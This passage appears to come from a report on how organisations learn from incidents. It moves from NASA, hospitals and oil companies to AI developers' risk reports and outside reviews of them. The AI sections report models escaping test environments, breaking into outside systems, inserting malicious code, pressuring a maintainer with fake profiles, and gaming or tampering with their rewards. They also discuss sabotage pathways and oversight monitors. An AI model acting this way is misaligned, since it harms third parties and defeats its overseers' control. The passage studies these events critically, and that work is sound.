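In these cases, somebody usually anticipated the harm, though not necessarily the organisation responsible for the hazard, and action came late. The volumes cannot show whether organisations have improved, because the agency did not choose comparable hazards from each decade and measure whether warnings came earlier.

Critics of precaution object instead that regulators can use it indiscriminately against new technologies, according to Cambridge Network, which also notes that the first volume covered concerns that later proved justified. The choice of cases has practical consequences because, as Gee observes in *More or less precaution?*, many laws and constitutions now include the precautionary principle, under which governments may act on a serious threat before they have full proof.

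The second volume partly addressed this criticism by covering subjects whose outcome was still uncertain, such as nanotechnology and mobile phones, and by including Hansen and Tickner's study of 88 alleged false alarms. But critics of regulation had nominated the 88 cases, so adding them to a collection of proven hazards does not make a fair sample of all warnings.

Nick Meynen recommended the European Environment Agency volumes to policymakers but criticised them for covering each hazard in a separate chapter. Someone reading the chapters one at a time could miss a cause shared by several hazards, much as NASA's reviewers did when they examined each piece of foam separately.

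### Why disasters leave better records

Suppose 1,000 new products come onto the market and 50 cause serious harm. People warn about 40 of the harmful products and 400 of the 950 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that warnings came before 80% of them. But only 9% of the 440 warnings were right, which shows how hard the decision was for an official who received them all at the time.

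Vaughan could draw on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents because a presidential commission had the power to demand them. An organisation that quietly fixes a fault rarely attracts that kind of inquiry. The Columbia board mentioned some of NASA's less famous successes. When engineers found wiring faults, or cracks in a part called a ball strut tie rod assembly, NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, until it had corrected the problem. NASA could therefore respond well to some warnings while getting used to others.

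Accepting risks was also very common. More than 700 Shuttle parts had the same official danger rating as the boosters, and Vaughan found the phrase "acceptable risk" in the charts for other components. Showing that such language predicts accidents would require comparing the parts that failed with the many that did not.

Better records can create a false pattern even within one case. Five of the seven known losses of foam from the ramp happened on Columbia's flights, which made that orbiter look unlucky or badly managed. But cameras had photographed the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, compared with 14 of Discovery's 30. The investigators concluded that this fuller photographic record probably explained why so many of the known losses were Columbia's.

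### Judging decisions after the outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Feynman compared NASA's decisions before Challenger to Russian roulette. The Columbia board replied that the comparison works only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's staff believed their analysis had shown each launch to be safe. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* has a similar problem in identifying the first "plausible" warning, since a warning can seem more plausible to someone who knows it was right.

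Documents written before an accident offer some protection against hindsight bias. In July 1985, six months before the Challenger accident, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that if a joint between booster segments failed in the same way as the nozzle joint, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan cautioned that "catastrophe" was a routine category at NASA, so managers may not have found the word alarming. But the warning was still specific, because Boisjoly also described how the failure could happen and asked for a team to fix the problem.

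The Columbia board found no similar record of growing concern about foam, so it is harder to argue that managers ignored a clear warning before Columbia's last flight. To recognise the danger, someone would have had to connect incidents that NASA had reviewed one at a time over two decades, and the agency still had no systematic procedure for spotting trends.

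## Fieldwork on why lessons are kept or lost

Most incidents never lead to a public inquiry, so researchers study how organisations respond to them by watching people at work, interviewing them and reading internal reports. A minor incident may be the first sign of a harm that an organisation has not listed. The next risk assessment benefits only if people notice the incident, report it, analyse it, act on the analysis, check that the action worked and remember the lesson.

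ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a review by a European association for safety and reliability, argues that learning is effective only if an organisation completes every step. Suppose a company succeeds at each of the six steps 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, only 26% of incidents complete all six. Perfecting the investigation step alone would raise this to 33%, while raising the success rate of every step to 90% would double it to 53%.

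Drupsteen-Sint's *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents* (2014) used a more detailed model, with 13 steps in its final version, to find where companies lose lessons. The research included a survey, three case studies and seven focus groups at industrial and construction companies. The companies struggled most with planning and evaluating improvements, so many made little use of what their investigations had found. They took part because they wanted to learn better from incidents, so other companies may have different weaknesses. Drupsteen-Sint also contributed to the ESReDA review, so the two sources are not fully independent.

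### Noticing and reporting

In a 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units, summarised by Psych Safety, Edmondson described a nurse who found a bag of lidocaine, a heart drug, hanging in place of heparin, a blood thinner. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six professionals had been responsible for their care before anyone noticed. Edmondson argued that failing to notice an error is as serious as making it.

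For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), Tucker and Edmondson watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and interviewed 12 nurses. They recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were problems, such as missing medicines or broken equipment, and 28 were errors. Nurses noticed problems because they had to deal with them before they could continue working, but people are usually unaware of an error while making it. A harm that doesn't interrupt anyone's work is likely to be similarly hard to notice.

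Nurses rarely reported the problems they noticed. When one nurse ran out of clean linen, she took several sets from another unit, which solved her problem but could have left that unit short. The nurses handled 93% of problems this way, doing only what they needed to continue caring for the patient. Only 7% of their responses drew attention to a problem so that someone could look into its cause, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted a brief word to a manager as drawing attention to it.

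In one exception, a new nurse left an intensive-care bed on the cancer ward. A cancer nurse returned it and also phoned the new nurse's manager to explain the mistake, so that it would not happen again. She began the call by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

The nurses had little spare time, and most of those the researchers watched for a full shift stayed late without pay, so laziness does not explain their silence. They took pride in solving problems themselves, and about 70% of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope alone. Drupsteen-Sint's focus groups also mentioned lack of time, as well as fear of negative consequences, mistaken beliefs, lack of knowledge and no sense of urgency.

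The sample included only nine hospitals, and one of them accounted for about a third of the observation time. But the researchers chose the other eight for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is unlikely to explain the results. Managers did not hear about problems partly because the nurses were skilled at working around them.

### Analysis and action

A report can lead to a shallow analysis. Tightening a loose bolt corrects one fault, but asking why inspections missed it may reveal a weakness that affects every bolt. The ESReDA review calls the second response double-loop learning because it also questions the assumptions and policies behind the fault.

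Aase and Nybø (2002), in *Organizational knowledge in high-risk industries*, cite John Carroll's research on incident reviews at nuclear plants. Reviewers tended to focus on the people closest to the event and to look for causes they already knew how to fix. Aase and Nybø also report that accident databases had plenty of detail about equipment but little about organisational causes. People reported human errors less often than technical faults, so an organisation could collect thousands of reports and still learn mostly about its equipment.

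People may also decide how to respond to an incident before they know its cause. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011), in *The gift of failure*, describe a hospital where separate groups chose their corrective actions before the official investigation of a serious incident had begun. Different departments learned different lessons from the incident. They warn that "Analysis is not learning", because learning also requires people to do something differently.

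Aase and a colleague examined about 2,000 corrective actions that Norwegian oil and gas companies had proposed in incident reports. Immediate repairs, such as tightening a bolt, made up 40%. Another 37% just passed on information, such as warning staff about a slippery floor. Only 12% were changes to procedures or technology.

The 12% is not a success rate, because some faults need only a quick repair and some proposed changes may never have happened. Aase and Nybø also acknowledged that written reports may miss informal learning. But if the same bolt keeps coming loose, records of completed repairs show that the company dealt with each incident without removing the cause.

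### Checking and remembering

Companies can confuse completing an action with achieving its purpose. One Norwegian oil company replaced about 800 handbooks of procedures and requirements with 18, but Aase and Nybø report that more than half of the staff studied afterwards knew nothing about the contents of the handbook on health, safety and environment.

Without checks on results, people may also stop reporting. Carroll and Fahlbruch argued that staff lose trust in the process when the results of recommendations are disappointing or unknown. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues used to suggest changes but had stopped because nobody seemed to listen.

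A lesson can be lost even after it produces a good safeguard, if people later remove the safeguard without knowing why it was there. The safety expert Trevor Kletz argued that only people have memories, and that people leave. The ESReDA review takes a broader view, in which an organisation can also keep knowledge in its equipment, its design rules and the routines that Levitt and March described. Keeping knowledge in these forms may slow the forgetting that researchers have inferred from accident statistics.

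Norwegian oil and gas companies spent heavily on databases of past experience, but the databases often had less effect than the companies had hoped. In studies from the 1990s, people developing offshore projects often found personal contacts and face-to-face conversations more useful than the databases. A safety manager complained that knowledge always reached a project too early or too late. A database entry can leave out the context that an engineer needs to judge whether an old lesson applies to a new design.

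Aase and Nybø retell a story about a chemical plant where workers ignored written instructions to wear protective equipment. The safety manager gathered them around a barrel of acid and dropped in a grilled chicken, which dissolved within seconds. The workers told their colleagues about the chicken, and people started wearing the equipment.

The story shows how a memorable demonstration might succeed where a memo fails, but it is only an anecdote. Aase and Nybø acknowledged that researchers had studied the weaknesses of databases more than the alternatives. An organisation that relies on personal contacts to store knowledge can also lose it when staff leave. A written record that names the people involved and explains their reasoning could help a newcomer find both the lesson and someone to ask about it.

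### When good safety figures hide major risks

Many industries have reduced minor injuries to a low level but still have occasional disasters. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, argue that safety management is partly responsible. Managers who focus on following rules and reducing injury counts may come to believe they have every risk under control. If bonuses or contracts depend on low counts, staff also have a reason to hide bad news.

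In 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well killed 11 people, after the drilling operation had supposedly gone six years without incidents or injuries. BP had warned in 2008 that it had too many risk processes to manage effectively. Blowouts have different causes from slips and cuts, so figures for those injuries could not have revealed the danger.

Dekker and Pitzer also cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, which found that lower rates of reported incidents were strongly associated with higher death rates (a correlation of −0.82). Under-reporting is one possible explanation, because a company can hide a minor injury much more easily than a death. The correlation does not show that hiding incidents caused the deaths, but it is a good reason to distrust a low incident count.

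Suppose a plant has 100 minor incidents in a year and staff report 40 of them. The next year it has 80 incidents, but staff report 60 because a new system encourages reporting. The plant has become safer, but its official count has risen by half, so managers who reward a falling count would penalise it.

The argument against compliance in general is weaker. Dekker and Pitzer selected literature about particular safety practices and described disasters at companies with good injury records. Like other collections of disasters, these examples cannot show how often a major risk goes unnoticed at companies with good injury records.

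They also argue that skilled workers keep complex systems safe by adapting rules to local conditions. The nurses' improvisation helped patients immediately, but because they rarely told anyone about it, the same problems could recur. An organisation may therefore need workers who can depart from a procedure, as well as a formal system for recording why they did.

Carroll and Fahlbruch cite commercial aviation and nuclear power as industries that use such systems well. Airlines collect information about near misses and accidents and share it across the industry. In nuclear power, industry bodies spread lessons and help plants assess themselves, so a plant can learn from an event it has never experienced. These examples do not show how many accidents the systems prevented, but informal conversation alone could hardly spread lessons so widely.

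Dekker and Pitzer accept that formal procedures can work in stable conditions, such as before surgery, when checklists have improved patient safety. Their evidence is a stronger argument against using injury counts as targets than against collecting reports. Managers can learn little about an unfamiliar danger from a count of minor injuries, but the description in a single report might reveal one.

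### AI incidents in company filings

Outsiders seldom see a company's incident reports, so some look for evidence in the documents it has to publish. American listed companies must describe their main risks in annual filings. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), large companies' recent filings had an average of 13 pages about risk.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether filings also cover harms that have already happened. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. They could link 307 of these to 21 listed American companies, and they searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

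| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general discussion of that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven incidents (2.3%) were identifiable. Of the 278 general discussions, 84 covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved, and the rest covered only one.

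The seven identifiable cases mostly involved large costs or legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that disclosure became more common over the period, but seven cases are too few to rule out a change.

A second person who classified a sample of the incidents disagreed about all three cases with only a legal consequence, so the true total could be as low as five. A check of every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents found no disclosure that the original search had missed. That result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%, but even at that rate, roughly nine in ten incidents would be missing from the filings.

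This does not show that the companies failed to learn. Securities law is meant to give investors important information, and many incidents may have been too small to affect a company's finances. A company could investigate a chatbot's error, correct it and add it to the next risk assessment without telling investors. It could also explain the incident on its website, which the study did not search. A company can also report a lawsuit without fixing the problem that led to it.

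The study also left out private companies and incidents the media missed, and four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) accounted for 78% of the sample. It does show that investors cannot use these filings to check whether companies learn from AI incidents, and that other developers will find few lessons in them.

Public accounts outside the filings also omit details that other organisations could use. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that AI developers and users reported too few of them. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a security company's review of 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. Only 24% of them had a fully disclosed root cause, and the median delay before disclosure was 70 days.

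### Conditions that help organisations learn

The fieldwork suggests that several conditions help organisations learn, mainly by showing what goes wrong without them. It does not measure how many harms these conditions would prevent.

People need to be able to report a problem without fear of punishment, and so do companies that report to a regulator. Timothy Laseter, a business professor, warns in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) that AI companies may hide weaknesses if they expect a report to trigger penalties or a shutdown. A law could protect the act of reporting while still holding a company responsible for the harm.

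In September 2026, the United States had no general requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they found in testing, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that several research and policy groups want a national incident database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses in its definition of an incident. The Norwegian experience suggests that such a database will achieve little unless someone analyses the reports and gets the lessons to people who can use them.

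Follow-up takes time, but recurring problems also use up staff time. The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that their hospitals could have prevented. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that this cost a 200-bed hospital at least $256,000 a year in nursing time. They also observed that managers who were present on the unit were more likely to hear about problems. To complete the follow-up, somebody has to check later whether the problem has stopped and tell the person who reported it.

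Stable staff or good records can preserve the lesson, but keeping the same staff isn't enough by itself. All the nurses had worked on their units for more than three years and still rarely raised the causes of problems. New staff can learn from records that explain why a safeguard exists and what happened before the organisation introduced it.

Independent reviewers need the authority to change decisions as well as question them. Dekker and Pitzer point out that whistleblowers often come from lower ranks, where people may understand a danger but have no power to deal with it. The nurses had a similar difficulty because many of their problems began in departments they did not control. A nurse who ran out of linen could only borrow more, but someone with authority over both the ward and the supply department could have changed how it was delivered.

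## What AI developers' successive risk assessments caught and missed

A large AI developer may release several models a year and assess each one, so it gets far more practice than a builder of rockets or reactors. But its models change quickly, and the catastrophes it worries about most have not happened, so the most useful evidence is what each assessment missed and how someone later found it.

### Expected and actual misuse at OpenAI

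In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-generating model called GPT-2 but released only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months while monitoring how people used them, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Like the biologists who relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA, OpenAI loosened its restrictions as it gained experience. But its experience with GPT-2 over those nine months was weak evidence about how people would use more capable models.

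In March 2022, OpenAI compared its expectations with how people had tried to misuse one of those successors, GPT-3. It had paid particular attention to disinformation campaigns, but people also used the model to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not anticipated some kinds of misuse, and had anticipated others but underestimated how common they would be.

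In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. Its release checks included no test for sycophancy, although researchers had studied the problem in language models for years. OpenAI then said it would add one, which should help prevent a repeat.

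### Anthropic's series of risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a better case for studying repeated assessment because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of the company's risk reports. These reports deal largely with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for assessments that company policy might later require.

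| Published | Main models | Pathways listed | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Several | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight, plus "other" | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Six, plus "other" | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Eight | Low |

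A pathway is a route by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The eight pathways include deliberately doing poor work on safety research, corrupting the training data of future models, copying itself to outside computers and distorting decisions in major governments. Anthropic used essentially the same eight in February and August. In April it left out the two that depended on outside use, because Mythos Preview was not on general release.

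For the October 2025 report, Anthropic examined Opus 4's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about its ability to see the model's reasoning. The exercise led Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially and to change its training to make models' reasoning easier for staff to monitor. This is some evidence that assessment, combined with outside review, can improve a list of dangers.

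Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 relied partly on the absence of warning signs from similar earlier models in wide use. Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning could not show that all its future models would be safe. In March, METR agreed with the report's risk rating but found several supporting claims weak. METR also knew of minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected that there was more.

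Anthropic's broader *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, covered sabotage, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", partly because of a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. In May, METR objected that the survey was too small, its questions coarse and its framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the rating, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

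By April, Anthropic had a much more capable model to assess, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave less weight to the good record of earlier models because Mythos Preview differed from Opus 4.6 more than previous releases had differed from each other. Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and warned that the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

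METR's reviews of these reports accepted the stated level of risk but criticised the reasoning. The absence of a catastrophe cannot show whether the ratings were right. If each of four reports covered a period with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one in all four periods would be 99.6%. If the chance per period were actually 1%, the chance of avoiding one would still be 96%.

Smaller incidents are more informative, but only if somebody notices them. In March, METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But in January, an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computer system during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. The incident does not refute METR's conclusion, which was about catastrophes, but it means the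 model's record was worse than either organisation knew in March.

### Listed and unlisted pathways

For the August report, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment more formally. In simplified notation, it divided the total risk into three parts:

R = R(listed) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered)

The first part is the risk that accidental misalignment causes harm through one of the eight pathways. The second is the risk that it causes harm in some other way. The third is the risk from misalignment that a person or an AI system creates on purpose.

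Anthropic then divided the listed part into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is:

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Suppose one kind has a 2% chance of existing, would cause one catastrophe on average if nothing stopped it, and faces safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm. It then contributes 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 expected catastrophes. Better training could reduce the 2% chance that it exists, and better monitoring could reduce the 10% of harm that the safeguards miss.

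Much of the case for low risk estimates rests on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. If the models would probably leave evidence, finding none is reassuring. For example, if the chance of serious misalignment is 5% before testing, a clean result lowers it to 0.5% when tests would reveal misalignment 90% of the time, but only to 3.6% when they would reveal it 30% of the time.

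There are no such numbers for the risks missing from the list. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient" and spends about two of the report's 186 pages on this claim. It essentially argues that staff searched carefully for ways in which misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and that the listed ones are those they found. In the experiments by Fischhoff and colleagues, people who saw a shortened fault tree underestimated how much was missing, so the fact that a list seems complete to its makers is weak evidence that it is.

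Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that ruling out the eight dangers Anthropic lists does not rule out others. Engineers choose safeguards with the listed dangers in mind, so success against those dangers is weaker evidence of safety against others than it would be if the engineers had not known the list in advance. An outside group could run a better test by writing its own list of dangers before seeing Anthropic's, then checking how many of them Anthropic's existing list and safeguards covered.

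NASA's experience gives some idea of how large the unlisted risk could be. The largest margin Benjamin and colleagues suggested adding was nine times the known risk, which would raise the 0.002 in the example to 0.02. AI models differ from rockets, so this multiplier could be far too high or too low for them. But if it were roughly right, Anthropic could halve the listed risk and barely change the total.

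### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company made the change because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had left it more uncertain, not because it had found a new pathway. Senior staff disagreed about the decision.

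This was reasonable. An organisation that has just learned of several unexpected incidents should raise its estimate for the "other" category, even if it can't yet say what else belongs there. Feynman treated past surprises in the Shuttle's engines the same way. But Anthropic expressed the increase by changing a word, so an outsider cannot tell whether "low" means twice the previous risk or twenty times.

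In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the "low" rating was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the rating could become out of date with the next model.

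Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions. For the reviews in October 2025, March and May, METR had also seen other unpublished material. The harsher verdict in October 2026 therefore doesn't reliably show whether Anthropic's reports had got better or worse.

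### Biological filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In August, it disclosed that these filters had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The fault also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges, so staff could find them later only by searching the raw transcripts.

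Anthropic had another Claude model search everything the contractors had written, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people were deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding none in that random sample is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% among the 378. The search would also have missed any misuse that the model didn't mark.

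In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of helping people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It correctly described its safeguards, which included filters and manual vetting of users who were exempt from them. But it did not consider the contractor platforms, where outside companies did the vetting and many did not do it well enough.

Anthropic corrected the old rating, which few organisations do, and now puts the February risk at "low". It also said the discovery had made it think undiscovered problems of this kind were more likely.

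Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the blocking biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The Next Web reports that nobody took customer data or the model.

### Tests that reached real computer systems

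On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The escape led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and announced them on 30 July.

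In these tests, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside company that built the test environment had left it connected by mistake. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal when testers measure what a model can do.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a different case on 4 August, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

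Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident involving Opus 4.6. Staff came across the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found all four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

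Finding all four incidents is encouraging but does not prove that the search would find nearly every incident. A method that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also designed the search after learning about these incidents, so the search may be better at finding similar incidents than unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic's routine monitoring did not detect any of these events when they happened. Another company's disclosure prompted the first search, and preparing material for an outside reviewer exposed the gap in that search. The Office of Rep. Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This fits the theory that outside critics and other organisations' records help more with problems an assessment doesn't list than repeating the assessment does. Airlines and nuclear plants similarly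 learn from events elsewhere.

### Had anyone listed this danger?

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment failures. Its models may have engaged in what Anthropic calls motivated reasoning, interpreting signs that they were on the real internet in a way that fitted what they had been told. They were also willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model.

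| Part of the incidents | Earlier assessments |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task | Listed in system cards and the April update |
| Motivated reasoning | Listed in system cards |
| Skill at working around restrictions | Listed in the April update |
| A test environment at another company that was not properly isolated | Missed, by Anthropic's own account |
| Break-ins at organisations with no part in the test | Not among the eight pathways |

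The behaviour was on record, which could count as anticipating the incidents under a generous standard. A strict standard would also require someone at Anthropic to have connected that behaviour to outside tests early enough to check the network settings, and nobody had. The British government's entry on emerging diseases before Covid-19 is hard to score for the same reason. Anthropic's pathways concentrated on AI developers and governments, and neither the February nor the August report included cybersecurity as a main threat category. Mowshowitz thought this omission odd, though he understood the argument that cyberattacks alone might not be catastrophic enough.

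According to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose list appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, then walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The first explanation would have led only to better test environments, while the later one was also a reason to change training.

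Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that can block a model's attempt to leave a test environment, end the task and alert a person. It now asks testing partners to isolate their systems by default, check the isolation before every test, state clearly what the model may access and watch the test as it runs. Anthropic had mostly relied on a single layer of protection. The new measures correct that weakness and could prevent similar incidents.

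### Better control of a known problem

Anthropic's work on cheating by its models is a clearer example of learning through repetition. During reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for completing tasks, and it sometimes finds ways to earn them without doing the work. Anthropic detected this in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training. It then built tools to look for the problem and improved them with each generation of models. In February 2026, staff noticed similar behaviour while training Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training to remove it.

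By spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those tasks only after repairing them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. An organisation can therefore get better at detecting problems and still fall behind if the work it has to check grows faster.

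Anthropic later tested whether such cheating could lead to more dangerous behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, then placed it in simulations that resembled the summer's incidents. The model attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models, and the same model before this training, did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause such behaviour, though it does not prove that they caused the real incidents. Because Anthropic ran the test after those incidents, it is an example of learning from a harm rather than anticipating one.

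### Fuller disclosure and moving thresholds

The February report was a little over 100 pages long and the August report was 186. Much of the added material was informative, including the filter gap and the corrected rating. The Next Web reported that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Disclosing a fault can help other developers look for the same one, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic, even if the company that discloses it has not become better at foreseeing faults.

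Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft section on misalignment for omissions. The review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for removing every detail of an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair. A model reviewing a report on its own safety has an obvious conflict of interest, so its praise deserves less weight than its specific complaints, which people with access can check.

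Better presentation can also leave an argument's main weakness in place. METR wrote a second version of its May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In this version, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it by itself.

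Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. More staff or computing power could explain part of that increase, so it does not establish whether the models had crossed the threshold.

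METR had raised the possibility before Anthropic's August report, a modest success for outside review. The threshold may have been less useful as an early warning, because METR published its doubts almost four months after the date they concerned. Anthropic's clearest tests could also no longer measure improvements, because the models already scored near the top. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

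Anthropic changed two of its thresholds in the August report, which makes the successive rounds harder to compare. The threshold for novel weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but now covers AI that can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic said its models might give significant help but did not meet the new definition. A company may have good reasons to make a threshold more precise. But if it changes the definition as its models approach the old one, a series of reports in which no model crosses the threshold does not show that risk has stayed steady. Publishing results under both definitions for at least one round would solve much of this problem.

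### Comparing developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices. These are the overall grades of six companies in its first three indexes.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
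| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D | F | D |

Five of the six had a higher grade at the end than at the start. This could reflect better practices, but the institute also changed its criteria and some of its reviewers, and companies can raise their grades by publishing more. Google DeepMind responded to the 2025 grades by saying that the index did not capture all of its safety work. None of the indexes compared the harms a developer had listed earlier with what later happened, so a rising grade is not evidence of better foresight.

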